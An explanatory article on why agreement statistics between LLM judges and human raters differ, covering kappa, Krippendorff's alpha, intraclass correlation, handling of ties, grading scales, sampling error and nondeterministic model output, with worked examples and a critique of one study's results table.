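# Why agreement statistics for LLM judges vary: random output, task differences and the human raters

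## LLM judges, agreement statistics and four proposed explanations

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare texts, usually ones written by another language model. Researchers use LLM judges to measure how well a model performs, to give feedback to a model in training, and to label data. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) organizes its analysis around these three uses. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) extracted the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. They found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 43% used human raters, and only 16% reported checking an LLM judge against people.

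People who check an LLM judge against human raters get an agreement figure that varies with the statistic, the judge model, the task and the raters. Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) at Amazon compared five models with human raters on summaries of a workplace survey. Their paper, *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, offers four explanations for the variation. Weighing them first requires knowing what a judge does and what the statistics measure.

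### Scoring one text and comparing two

The simplest LLM judge scores one text at a time. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) includes a typical prompt, which contains the instruction the text was answering, the text itself, an example of an answer worth full marks, and a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means. The judge must write feedback first and then give its verdict as a whole number.

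In a comparison, the prompt holds one question and two answers, labelled A and B, and the judge has to pick the better one. A judge's comparisons can differ from its scores, even though the sample prompts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) name much the same qualities for both formats, including helpfulness and accuracy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers in both formats, fifty times each. The two answers' average scores were only 0.19 points apart for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale, with no significant overall preference. The judges still picked winners when they compared the same answers. An agreement figure for scores is therefore weak evidence of how the same judge will do on comparisons.

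Researchers check LLM judges against human ratings largely by tradition. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards* that human judgment has long been the gold standard in this kind of measurement. The human rating used for the check, or the combination of several ratings, is called the reference label. Chehbouni and colleagues add that matching the reference label covers only one aspect of validity. People can be wrong, and a judge trained on human writing may make the same mistakes.

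### What the statistics measure

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to understand but misleading, because raters who ignored the texts would still agree on some items. Two raters who choose at random would match on about half the items with two categories, and about a third with three. Uneven categories make the problem worse. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of two raters who each put 95% of items in one of two categories. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

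Cohen's kappa takes the chance part out. Write Aₒ for the observed agreement and Aₑ for the expected agreement, which is what the two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses every category. Then:

kappa = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it. Aₑ is calculated by multiplying, for each category, the share of items that one rater put there by the share that the other did, then adding up the products.

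Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool, regardless of item. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, missing ratings and several kinds of scale (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). The distance between two ratings depends on the scale. Nominal alpha sets the distance at 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch, so 1 and 3 are as far apart as 2 and 3. Ordinal alpha treats ratings as ranks. To calculate the distance, it counts all the ratings in the pool from the lower rank up to the higher one, subtracts half of those at the two end ranks, and squares the result.

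Suppose a person and a judge have each rated ten summaries from 1 to 3 (the ratings are made up):

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The person and the judge agree on eight of the ten, so Aₒ is 0.80. The person gave seven 3s, two 2s and a 1, and the judge gave eight 3s and two 2s. That makes Aₑ = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.60, and kappa = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

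Alpha pools the twenty ratings: fifteen 3s, four 2s and one 1. Twenty ratings make 190 pairs, and 79 of those are mismatches (60 pair a 2 with a 3, 15 pair a 1 with a 3, and 4 pair a 1 with a 2). Nominal Dₑ is therefore 79/190, or 0.416. Dₒ is 2/10, so alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.416 = 0.52. Alpha is close to kappa here, as it usually is. They differ slightly because kappa keeps each rater's distribution of ratings separate, while alpha combines them, and because alpha corrects for small samples.

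Ordinal alpha uses the squared distances between ratings. For 1 and 2, the count is 1 + 4, less half of 5, which gives 2.5 and a square of 6.25. The same steps give 90.25 for 2 and 3, and 144 for 1 and 3. The table has one mismatch of 2 against 3 and one of 1 against 2, so Dₒ = (90.25 + 6.25) / 10 = 9.65. The average squared distance over all 190 pairs of ratings is 40, so alpha is 1 − 9.65/40 = 0.76. The same ratings from this person and this judge therefore give an agreement of 80%, 0.50, 0.52 or 0.76, depending on the statistic.

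Rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, not their level. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Rho for the ten summaries is 0.81. If a judge rated every text one point too high, neither measure would fall, and something close to this happens in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges on legal search results and answers. Llama 2 70B gave the same rating as people only 26% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07, but its rho was 0.68.

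The intraclass correlation treats ratings as numbers and gives the share of their total variance that comes from differences between the items. It has two common versions:

absolute agreement = items / (items + raters + residual)

consistency = items / (items + residual)

Each word stands for the variance from that source. The consistency version leaves out the variance from one rater marking higher than another. For the ten summaries, consistency is 0.73 and absolute agreement is 0.71, because the judge's average rating is 0.2 points higher than the person's. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) say in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency figure larger than the agreement figure is a sign of bias. The same statistic can also measure how well a judge's repeated ratings agree. Yagubyan treats each repeated run (a complete call to the judge on the same item with the same prompt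 and settings) as a separate rater.

### Seventy summaries and five judges

The survey behind the Amazon study asked full-time workers in many countries for one thing about work that senior leaders should know. It drew more than 13,000 comments, which Bedemariam and colleagues divided by business line into 70 sets. A Claude model then summarised each set as three themes. Every theme had a name, a description of three or four sentences and one representative comment, and the raters had to decide whether those parts fitted together: 1 for not aligned, 2 for somewhat aligned, 3 for completely aligned. People and models worked from the same criteria. The models are all old ones by now, and they agreed with the human ratings as follows:

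| Judge | Percent agreement | Kappa | Spearman's rho | Ordinal alpha | Nominal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Percent agreement is fairly high, at 76 to 79%, but kappa is only 0.34 to 0.44. Ordinal alpha is 0.49 to 0.60, below the study's own minimum of 0.67 for acceptable agreement. Which judge is best depends on the statistic, since Sonnet 3.5 has the highest kappa but is tied for the lowest percent agreement. The study gives no margin of error for any of these figures.

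The models mostly agreed more with one another than with people. Claude 2.1 and Titan Express had 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.70, but Titan Express and Sonnet 3.5 had only 74% agreement and a kappa of 0.32. In some disagreements between people and models, a model gave full marks to a theme in which people found a problem, such as a comment that did not fit the description.

Bedemariam and colleagues propose four explanations for the variation. First, the statistics depend on different features of the data, kappa on how often each rater uses each category and alpha on the type of scale. Second, model output is partly random. Third, certain models may have slight advantages on specific criteria or in specific content domains. Fourth, human raters differ in expertise and in how they interpret the guidelines.

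All four explanations are plausible, but the study's data are relevant only to the first. Each row of the table shows different statistics for the same ratings, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.60 for Sonnet 3.5 must come from the choice of statistic or from an error in calculation.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. The study reports a temperature of 0, at which the model should always choose the most likely token. Some randomness can remain at that setting because, as Yagubyan notes, the way a provider batches requests and rounds numbers may still change the output. The study reports no repeated runs, so nobody can tell how much randomness remained in its verdicts.

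The design also could not reveal special strengths, such as whether Llama is unusually good at judging fluency or medical text. Raters judged only alignment, and only in workplace comments. The 70 sets came from different business lines, but the study does not give results by line or by criterion.

The study treats the human raters as a single group and does not report how many there were, what they knew about the subject or how often they agreed with each other. The missing agreement rate matters most, because a judge that matches people on 79% of themes is doing badly if people match each other on 95%, but about as well as can be expected if they match on 80%.

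Another problem with the raters as an explanation is that all five rows use the same human ratings of the same summaries. Careless or inexpert raters could lower every row, but they cannot by themselves explain the gap between Llama's 79% and Nova Pro's 76%. That gap must come from the judges, either from a lasting difference between the models or from chance in a single run.

### Random error and lasting differences

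Random and systematic error need different remedies, because repeating a measurement and averaging the results reduces only random error. The JCGM, the international committee that publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". Its average over infinitely many repetitions is normally zero. The remaining error is systematic.

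Suppose a judge's score for a summary varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the judge is also too lenient by 0.4 points. If the run-to-run errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, to 0.2 for nine runs and 0.02 for 900. Averaging doesn't reduce the leniency, which is still 0.4 points in both cases.

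Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work this out for a whole benchmark, a standard set of test scenarios. A model writes m answers to each of n scenarios, and K judges, drawn from a panel of P, score every answer. The variance of the average score is then:

scenario / n + generation / (n × m) + residual / (n × m × K) + (judge / K) × (P − K) / (P − 1)

Each word again stands for the variance from that source, and "generation" means the random differences between one model's answers to the same scenario. More scenarios shrink the first three terms. The last term contains neither n nor m, so it shrinks only as more judges take part, and it reaches zero when the whole panel has scored everything. Even then, any leniency shared by the whole panel stays in the score, because the formula compares each judge with the panel's average, not with people.

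Averaging repeated ratings reduces the error caused by randomness in a model's output. It does not remove errors that recur every time, such as those caused by a model's weakness in one domain or by a rater who reads "somewhat aligned" more strictly than a colleague does. Human ratings also vary randomly, and a person may rate the same summary differently on a second reading. To separate random from systematic error, a researcher needs several runs of the judge on each item and several human raters per item, some of whom rate the same items twice.

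## How the choice of statistic and the number of items change the result

Some of the differences in the Amazon study's table need no cause in the judges or the raters. They can come from how the statistics work, or from chance in a sample of 70 summaries. Expected agreement is a good place to start. Bedemariam and colleagues do not report it, but rearranging the formula for kappa recovers it:

Aₑ = (Aₒ − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

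| Judge | Percent agreement | Kappa | Implied expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.34 | 0.64 |

Sonnet 3.5 has the lowest expected agreement, which would explain how it came first on kappa and joint last on percent agreement. If people gave 3s to 75% of the themes and 2s to the rest, Claude 2.1's expected agreement of 0.64 would mean that it gave 3s to 79%, and Sonnet's 0.57 would mean that it gave 3s to 64%. A judge that gives fewer top marks would then match people less often by chance, so the same number of matches gives it a higher kappa.

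### Two rows that cannot both be right

That explanation only works if the table is correct, and two of its rows contain a contradiction. When two raters have both rated every item, nominal alpha is almost never higher than kappa. Alpha calculates expected agreement from the two raters' pooled ratings. Pooling can't lower expected agreement, because the square of the average of two shares is at least as large as their product, and higher expected agreement means a lower score. Only alpha's correction for small samples raises it relative to kappa, by about (1 − alpha) / 2N for N items, which is 0.005 for 70 items and less than 0.002 for 210.

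Titan Express has a kappa of 0.35 and a nominal alpha of 0.41. Rounding accounts for 0.01 of the gap at most.

Sonnet's row has the opposite problem. With 76% agreement and an alpha of 0.35, the pooled expected agreement must be about 0.63. The expected agreement used for kappa can be lower if the two raters used the categories at different rates, but they disagreed on only 24% of themes, which limits how much those rates can differ. At the extreme, expected agreement falls to 0.60 and kappa rises to 0.40, which is still below the 0.44 in the table.

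Swapping the two kappas would make both rows possible. Titan would then have the highest kappa of the five, and Sonnet would drop to 0.35, just above Nova Pro. Swapping the two alphas instead would also make both rows possible, and Sonnet would stay first. Swapping the alphas fits the rest of the table slightly better. Titan and Claude 2.1 gave the same rating on 91% of themes, so their expected agreement with people should be similar. Claude's is 0.64, while Titan's is 0.66 with its printed kappa and would be 0.61 with Sonnet's. Both swaps are only possibilities, and the mistake could be something else. The figures are from the paper's second version, so anyone relying on them should check for a later one. Until then, Sonnet's first place on kappa is too uncertain to need explaining.

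### How much error 210 ratings leave

Even a correct table would only describe one sample of themes. Another 70 summaries from the same survey would have given different figures, and the standard error measures how different they would typically be. A common approximation for kappa, which treats expected agreement as known, is:

standard error = √(Aₒ × (1 − Aₒ) / N) / (1 − Aₑ)

The 70 summaries had three themes each, which makes 210 ratings. Claude 2.1's kappa of 0.41 has a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.56. All five judges' kappas fall inside that interval.

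That calculation assumes 210 independent ratings. Three themes from one summary share a business line, a set of comments and a single call to the model that wrote them, so a judge that rates one theme incorrectly may well do the same with the next. If the judge always rated all three correctly or all three incorrectly, the study would in effect have only 70 observations, and the standard error would be 0.14. The true standard error is somewhere between these two values. If the correlation between themes of the same summary were 0.3, the 210 ratings would carry about as much information as 131 independent ones, and the standard error would be 0.10.

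The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that extracts legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments. The system found 28 of the 47 issues that one expert had listed in 20 judgments, or 59.6%. Treating the 47 issues as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The researchers instead resampled whole judgments 10,000 times and got an interval of 42% to 85%.

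Bedemariam and colleagues used Spearman's rho to decide whether they had enough data. Rho can't show whether a sample is large enough, because it can be high by luck in a tiny one.

When two judges rate the same themes and are compared with the same human ratings, a theme that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. The error of the difference between them is therefore smaller than two separate intervals suggest, and a paired comparison takes this into account. Llama 3.3 matched people on 79% of themes and Nova Pro on 76%, a difference of about six themes. The two models gave the same rating on 84% of themes, where they either both matched people or both missed, so only the other 34 or so themes can separate them. If exactly one model matched people on each of these, the split was about 20 to 14 in favor of Llama 3.3. A split at least that uneven would occur about two times in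 five if each model were equally likely to be the one that matched.

The largest gap in the kappa column is between Sonnet at 0.44 and Nova Pro at 0.34. Both have the same percent agreement, so the whole gap comes from expected agreement. If the raters used almost only 2s and 3s, the table's pairwise figures imply a standard error of 0.07 or 0.08 for this difference, ignoring clustering. The gap is then about 1.3 standard errors, and it is the largest of the ten gaps between five judges, so some of it is probably luck. A study would need roughly 900 independent themes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10.

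The differences between the five models therefore need no explanation yet, but that doesn't show the models are equally good, since a study of this size would miss fairly large differences. Sampling is less likely to explain why all five kappas are far below 1 and why the models mostly agreed more with one another than with people. For example, Claude 2.1 had a kappa of 0.70 with Titan and 0.41 with people. That difference is almost three standard errors if the themes are independent, but only about 1.6 if each summary counts once.

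### When one category takes nearly everything

Percent agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions even when the judges stay the same. *ContextAdapt* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether outcomes were correct in two datasets. The judges agreed on 90.8% of items in the first dataset and 83.7% in the second, but kappa rose from 0.453 to 0.491. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was 83% in the first dataset and 68% in the second. One verdict must have been so common in the first dataset that chance alone would have produced most of the observed agreement.

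*Judging the Judges* (2024) found a similar pattern against human labels, using Scott's pi, which resembles kappa but pools the two raters' distributions as alpha does. Llama 3 8B agreed with the human labels well over 80% of the time, but its pi was only 0.59. Gemma 2B, a very small model, had a higher percent agreement than a simple exact-match check of the text but a lower pi. Even judges with more than 90% agreement could assign scores that were over ten points off.

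Kappa can fall below zero in the same way. Two experts in tax law graded the summaries that Piccioli and colleagues' system wrote, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the form of the summary, they gave the same grade on 78.6% of 28 issues and were never more than one point apart. Kappa was −0.11. The published averages, 4.86 and 4.93, are enough to rebuild the full table of grades, because only one set of counts fits them:

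| | Second expert gave 5 | Second expert gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First expert gave 5 | 22 | 2 |
| First expert gave 4 | 4 | 0 |

The agreement expected by chance is (24/28 × 26/28) + (4/28 × 2/28) = 0.806, slightly more than the 0.786 observed, so the experts' agreement was worse than chance. The first expert marked down four summaries and the second marked down two different ones. If the second expert's two 4s had gone to summaries that the first had also marked down, agreement would have been 93% and kappa 0.63, which many researchers would call substantial.

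Piccioli and colleagues regard this as a known defect of kappa and prefer a family of coefficients by the statistician Kilem Gwet. The simplest, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement:

Aₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

K is the number of categories, and πₖ is the average share of ratings that the two raters put in category k. AC1 is based on the assumption that raters agree by luck only on items where they guess, and that raters who nearly always choose the same category are probably not guessing much. As one category's share of the ratings nears 100%, the expected agreement approaches 1 for kappa but 0 for AC1. For the 28 summaries, the expected agreement for AC1 is 0.05, which gives an AC1 of 0.77. The researchers report an AC2 of 0.98. AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, and a one-point miss on their five-point scale earns 94% of the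 credit for an exact match.

The case against AC1 is that it can be high even when the raters haven't read anything. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two raters each put 95% of items in one category. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, their kappa would correctly be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.90. A judge that can't tell good texts from bad ones can therefore still get a high AC1. The two tax experts' AC1 of 0.98 shows that both found the 28 summaries well written, but not that they could pick out the weaker ones, and on these summaries they didn't.

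The best statistic to use depends on the purpose of the check. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) needed pairs of equally good answers to test whether judges favour an answer merely because it displays citations. Two annotators checked 200 pairs and agreed on 92%, with both calling 183 of them equivalent. The study reports an AC1 of 0.918 and a PABAK of 0.840 (for two categories, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one). If the only labels are "equivalent" and "not equivalent", kappa would be between 0.07 and 0.10. The low kappa matters little here, because the researchers only needed to know that most of the pairs were equivalent. Someone who wants a judge to find the few bad summaries in a good batch needs a sample with enough bad summaries in it, and either kappa or a count of how many the judge caught.

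Kappa doesn't remove every effect of uneven verdicts either. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested LLM judges on the tool calls of AI agents, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Average agreement between judges rose from 79.1% with the answer to 92.6% without it, and kappa rose from 0.419 to 0.559. The study attributes the higher agreement to the prompt narrowing the range of verdicts, not to real consensus. Two judges who share a habit agree more often than chance predicts, and kappa counts that agreement in full.

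### What happens to ties

Judges that compare two answers can often declare a tie, and researchers differ on whether to count ties. The choice can move percent agreement by 20 points or more. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers, and reported their results both ways. The kappas below are calculated from their percentages for the first part of each question. They assume the study's chance levels for expected agreement, a third with ties and a half without.

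| First part of each question | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% (kappa 0.49) | 85% (kappa 0.70) |
| Two people | 63% (kappa 0.45) | 81% (kappa 0.62) |

The study's best-known result, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, comes from the right-hand column. That column contains 859 of the 1,343 votes comparing GPT-4 with a person.

Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. A judge that is easily swayed by order therefore has more ties, and leaving them out removes many of its worst verdicts. In their second dataset, from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched people on 64% of votes when ties were included, GPT-3.5 on 54% and Claude on 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87%, 83% and 84%. GPT-4's lead shrank from ten or eleven points to three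 or four because 63% of its votes remained, compared with only about half for the other two.

Confusion over ties also seems to explain a more recent warning, in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper, which tested 21 judges, attributes the gap to chance, since expected agreement is about a third with three balanced verdicts. But 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775. To get 0.48, expected agreement would have to be 0.71.

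The study's percentage leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. The study doesn't say whether kappa does too, but its figures suggest that both kappa and alpha include ties. Suppose people called 22% of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between the two answers, while the judge never called a tie and also split its verdicts evenly. Claude Sonnet 4 matched people on 84.3% of the comparisons that had a human winner, so its agreement over all comparisons would be 0.78 × 0.843, or 66%. The agreement expected by chance would be 0.39, kappa would be 0.44 and alpha would be 0.42, close to the reported 0.440 and 0.423. The same assumptions give GPT-4o-mini a kappa of 0.40 and an alpha of 0.38, close to the reported 0.396 and 0.376.

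So kappa almost certainly includes the ties. Norman and colleagues measure a gap of 34 to 41 points between percent agreement and kappa on MT-Bench and attribute all of it to chance agreement. For Claude Sonnet 4, about 18 of the 40 points come from putting the ties back, and the other 22 come from correcting for chance. Their advice to report kappa still holds, but the claim should be that 85% agreement without ties corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70 on the same comparisons, and that the same judge's kappa may be only 0.45 to 0.50 when ties are included.

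It is realistic to assume that a judge rarely calls ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties, even though the tie option also covered pairs of equally bad answers. It agreed with people on more of the clear wins than the study's other method, which scored answers by the separate facts they contained. But it also chose the opposite winner more often, in 1,102 cases against 817. A judge that rarely calls ties must miss nearly all the ties that people call, however well it does on the other comparisons.

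Whether those misses matter depends on what a tie means. Zhao and colleagues separate ties between equivalent answers, which are correct, from ties on borderline pairs, where people are also unsure, and ties on pairs with a difference in quality that people can see. They found that strict instructions to ignore citations could turn correct decisions into ties of the last kind. A percentage that leaves out the judge's ties would omit these errors, and the judge's remaining verdicts could all be right.

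Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of models to almost 100% for very unequal ones. A researcher can therefore get a much higher agreement figure just by including more unequal pairs.

### Grading scales and partial credit

Exact agreement usually falls when a scale has more points, because two raters have more ways to disagree. Merging categories has the opposite effect. In the ten made-up summaries from the previous section, kappa was 0.50. If 1 and 2 are merged into one "has a problem" category, the person and the judge agree on nine summaries, expected agreement is 0.62, and kappa rises to 0.74.

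Weighted kappa keeps the scale and counts larger disagreements as worse. With linear weights, a two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement, and with quadratic weights four times as much. Weighting can raise the score, as ordinal alpha does in the Amazon table, or lower it, depending on how far apart the differing grades are. Piccioli and colleagues' two experts graded how broadly the system had framed an issue. When their grades differed, they were usually close, and kappa for the whole set rose from 0.40 with linear weights to 0.48 with quadratic ones. For the quality of the extracted reasoning, where a few grades were two or more points apart, it fell from 0.24 to 0.13.

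The range of the scale may also affect how raters behave. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on three scales: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could give fractional grades on all three, so the shorter scales did not force them to round. The researchers compared the students' average grade for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

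The study recommends 0–5 on this basis, but the evidence for a single best scale is weak. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, and the best scale was 0–10 for MT-Bench and 0–100 for STS-B, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. With 25 items and an intraclass correlation near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.15. MT-Bench's correlations on the three scales were 0.517, 0.570 and 0.470, so their order could easily be due to chance.

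There is better evidence that changing the scale changes a model's grades. Once converted to a common range, the models' STS-B grades on the three scales agreed closely, with an average intraclass correlation of about 0.94. For MT-Bench the average was 0.74, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, had 0.48. Some of the disagreement may be due to randomness rather than the scale, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

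The dominant-category problem also appears with numerical scores in Li and colleagues' results. On the 0–5 scale, people and models differed by an average of 8.5% of the range for MT-Bench and 10.2% for STS-B. They were closer on MT-Bench, but its intraclass correlation was 0.517, against 0.905 for STS-B. When most answers deserve similar grades, even a small error lowers the intraclass correlation a lot. Pooling very different tasks raises the correlation. The pooled figure of 0.853 is far above the 0.52 to 0.58 for the three benchmarks with the lowest agreement, because the pool contains much larger differences between items than any of those three.

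These choices can decide which models count as good judges. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three human annotators graded the same 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade. Only 27 of them passed a second test, based on kappa, which required a model to agree with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. A model could fall short by up to one standard deviation, which Han and colleagues calculated from just three kappas, one for each pair of annotators. With a limit of half a standard deviation, 18 models would have passed, and with a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 would have passed.

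## Random variation between runs of the same judge

The calculations so far treated each judge's ratings as fixed. If Bedemariam and colleagues had run their five judges again on the same 70 summaries, some verdicts might have changed, and so might the kappas. This is their second explanation for the variation, and the easiest of the four to test because it requires only repeated runs and no new human ratings.

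### From token probabilities to a verdict

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The sampler, the part of the software that picks the next token, turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose a judge is about to write its rating of a theme, and at a temperature of 1 the token "3" has a probability of 0.70 and "2" has 0.30. The sampler picks a token at random with these probabilities, so the judge gives a 2 in 30% of runs. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of 2s falls to 16%. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The judge then gives a 3 every time. The scores of the two tokens haven't changed,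 but repeated runs no longer show how close they are.

Most judges write some reasoning before the verdict, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early random choice can decide the score. Suppose a judge choosing between 2 and 3 mentions in 30% of runs that the comment doesn't fit the theme's description. It gives a 2 in 90% of the runs that mention this and a 3 in 95% of the runs that don't. Overall, it gives a 2 in 30.5% of runs, and two runs disagree 42% of the time. Yet in any single run, the more likely rating has a probability of 0.90 or 0.95 at the final token, which doesn't show how much the verdict depended on the earlier reasoning.

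Greedy decoding doesn't always give the verdict that sampling gives most often. If one opening sentence has a probability of 0.40 and leads to a score of 3, and two others have probabilities of 0.30 each and lead to a 2, then 60% of sampled runs end in a 2. Greedy decoding always takes the first opening and ends in a 3.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

An LLM can produce different text from the same prompt, even with greedy decoding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judging among the practices that rely on the false assumption that the text will be the same each time.

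The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Language models use many more digits, but they also add far more numbers to score each token.

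The order of the additions changes because providers process several users' requests together, in a batch. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the same request can share a batch with different requests from run to run, and graphics processors split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. The small differences then pass from layer to layer and from token to token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the best-known account of the problem, says the main reason is that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025), so a judge's verdict can depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

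The older explanation, that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, is incomplete according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), because the individual operations can give identical results as long as the batch has the same shape. Fixing the seed, the number that makes the sampler's draws repeatable, does not guarantee identical output, because the arithmetic can still vary with the batch's shape.

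Rounding error usually has no visible effect, because the top-ranked token leads by far more than the error. When two tokens are almost tied, however, a tiny difference can swap them, and all the text that follows can then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. Such cases are rare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds differed at only a small number of token positions. A judge that writes a page of reasoning encounters more near-ties than one that writes a single label.

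Rounding differences do change the scores. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as a judge and repeated each measure ten times on 200 samples. Even at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed, the standard deviation of a sample's score averaged about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People who run a model on their own machines can now avoid the problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that the common serving frameworks have begun to adopt operations that give the same result for any batch size. The developers of SGLang, one of these frameworks, had found that its output varied even at a temperature of 0. With the new operations, they trained a small model twice and got identical training curves, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

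Researchers who use a commercial service can set the temperature only if the service allows it. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran all 21 of their judges at a temperature of 0, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of these three models. Their study therefore doesn't show whether this setting is available with full reasoning, or in flagship models released since then. Researchers need to check the documentation for the exact model and mode they use, and report the temperature that applied.

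### How often judges change their verdicts

With sampling on, a judge's ratings can vary a great deal between runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each with the same prompts and settings. On SummaC, a benchmark that asks whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen 3 32B.

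An alpha is easier to picture as a flip rate, the chance f that a judge departs from its usual verdict on an item. Suppose f is the same for every item and the judge uses both labels equally often. Two runs agree if both depart or neither does, which happens with probability (1 − f)² + f². Chance agreement is one half, so the alpha between runs is (1 − 2f)². On these assumptions, the three alphas correspond to flip rates of about 21%, 10% and 6%.

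Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in self-agreement. This is expected because alpha describes how well any two runs agree, so adding runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise it.

The judges were less stable on MT-Bench, where alpha was 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for the DeepSeek model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

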